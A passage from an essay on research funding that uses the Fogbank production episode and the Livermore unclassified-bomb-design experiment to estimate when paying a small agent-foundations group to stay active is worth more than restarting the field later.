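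NNSA knew that this was one of its biggest risks and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for learning. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and paid for more work there only in 2004, when it saw that the factory would be delayed. It set the substitute aside because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

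In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep a different plant ready to assemble warheads, including maintaining its technicians' skills. So the direct cost of recovering the knowledge was less than a third of the total, and the rest came from the delay and the need for a backup.

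NNSA did recover the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports successful production since spring 2008. The solution seems to have involved an impurity, according to *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico on an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The original workers might have depended on the impurity without knowing it, in which case even complete records would have left it out.

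People have drawn opposite lessons from the episode. Supporters of new warheads used it as evidence that old ones had become too hard to maintain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning and management at NNSA mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. The Center opposes new nuclear weapons, so it has a reason to favour this conclusion, but GAO's account largely supports it. GAO noted that the factory's delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. The $69 million therefore overestimates what forgetting costs a well-run organisation. It is still a fair warning to a funder who expects to restart a field smoothly, since real organisations make mistakes. After an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned itself in writing not to assume that it could repeat something just because it had done so once.

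Fogbank was easier to recover than a theory of agency would be in one important way. NNSA had made the material before, so it knew the material could exist and could test each new batch against known requirements. A theorist rebuilding agent foundations has no finished product to compare with, and might repeat an old mistake for years without a failed test to reveal it. Theory is easier to recover in other ways, because it needs no factory or safety inspections and anyone can download *Embedded Agency*.

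### Can people rebuild from papers alone?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied whether nuclear weapons could in effect be forgotten. They wrote in The Independent that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller to stay away from the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design work would be simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that much of the skill of bomb design was tacit, so if a generation of designers retired without training successors, later designers would have to reinvent part of it.

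Nobody knows whether the claim is right about the United States, because the country never let its weapons designers disappear. After it stopped testing nuclear explosives, it kept its weapons laboratories open and paid them to maintain the existing warheads. GAO puts spending on refurbishment alone at about $2.1 billion from 2003 to 2008.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. Capable newcomers can therefore recover a great deal from public sources, at least when they only need to produce a design. The physicists did not have to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi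 described would have mattered at that stage.

This is some encouragement for agent foundations, whose products are also on paper, but the three physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could rely on well-established physics. Agent foundations researchers are still looking for the equivalent of that physics. Newcomers could probably reconstruct the theorems on self-trust or infra-Bayesianism from the published work. It would be harder to work out why Demski or Kosoy considers one definition promising and another a dead end, unless someone had written down the failed attempts.

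### When is a small group worth keeping?

A funder who doubts a field but might want it later can pay a few people to keep it alive. Kosoy's laboratory gives a realistic price of about $0.4 million a year, or $2 million for five years. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will need the field at the end of that time. Keeping the group then pays if

cost of restarting > cost of keeping the group / chance of needing it = $2 million / 0.3 ≈ $6.7 million

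Restarting the research would require money for training and would also delay the work. Suppose a restart took three rounds of AFFINE's full programme, at $1.6 million each. Avoiding that expense of about $4.8 million would not by itself justify keeping the group. But if the restart also delayed the research by six years, as in the example with eight theorists, avoiding each year of delay would have to be worth only about $300,000 to make up the difference. Anyone who thinks the theory has a real chance of preventing a catastrophe would put the figure much higher. The delay would make no difference, however, if AGI arrived before the research could have finished even without interruption.

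The rule is too strict in counting the group's own research as worthless. Two people working for five years may produce something useful, and they can teach. But the rule is too generous in assuming that the group would disband without funding. Demski and Garrabrant continued after MIRI stopped paying them. If there is an even chance that the researchers would continue without the money, the money makes a difference only half the time, and the threshold doubles.

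| Assumption | Restarting must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 30% chance of needing the field | $6.7 million |
| Even chance that the group would survive without the money | $13.3 million |
| Even chance that AI makes restarting ten times cheaper | $12.1 million |
| AI certain to make restarting ten times cheaper | $66.7 million |
| 30% chance that someone will want the field, 20% chance that it is sound | $33.3 million |
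| Field certainly mistaken | No amount is enough |

Each row changes one assumption from the first row, and the amounts are what restarting would cost without help from AI. If AI is sure to cut that cost to a tenth, $2 million is a poor investment unless restarting would otherwise be extremely expensive. However, a funder should not assume such a large cut. AI has been far better at proving theorems than at choosing definitions, and a restarted field would have to begin with the definitions. People would also need time to learn enough to check the AI's work.

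Doubts about the ideas matter more than a funder might expect. The 30% in the first row is the chance that the field will turn out to be both wanted and sound. If a funder instead puts the chance that people will want a theory of agency at 30%, and the chance that the existing approach is right at 20%, the figure to use is the product, 6%. If the approach was mistaken from the start, a new group might do better than the old one because it would not inherit the mistake. A small group that depends on one grant also has reasons to keep believing in its subject, so the funder should agree on milestones with it in advance.

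How the group uses the money also matters. NNSA kept its pilot plant for Fogbank but used it much less than planned, and so missed chances to learn about the process before full production began. A theorist on a retainer who neither works on open problems nor teaches anyone would be similarly underused. Keeping two people is much safer than keeping one, because some of the knowledge would remain if either left. They could also start training a third for about $6,000, the price per student of AFFINE's seminar.
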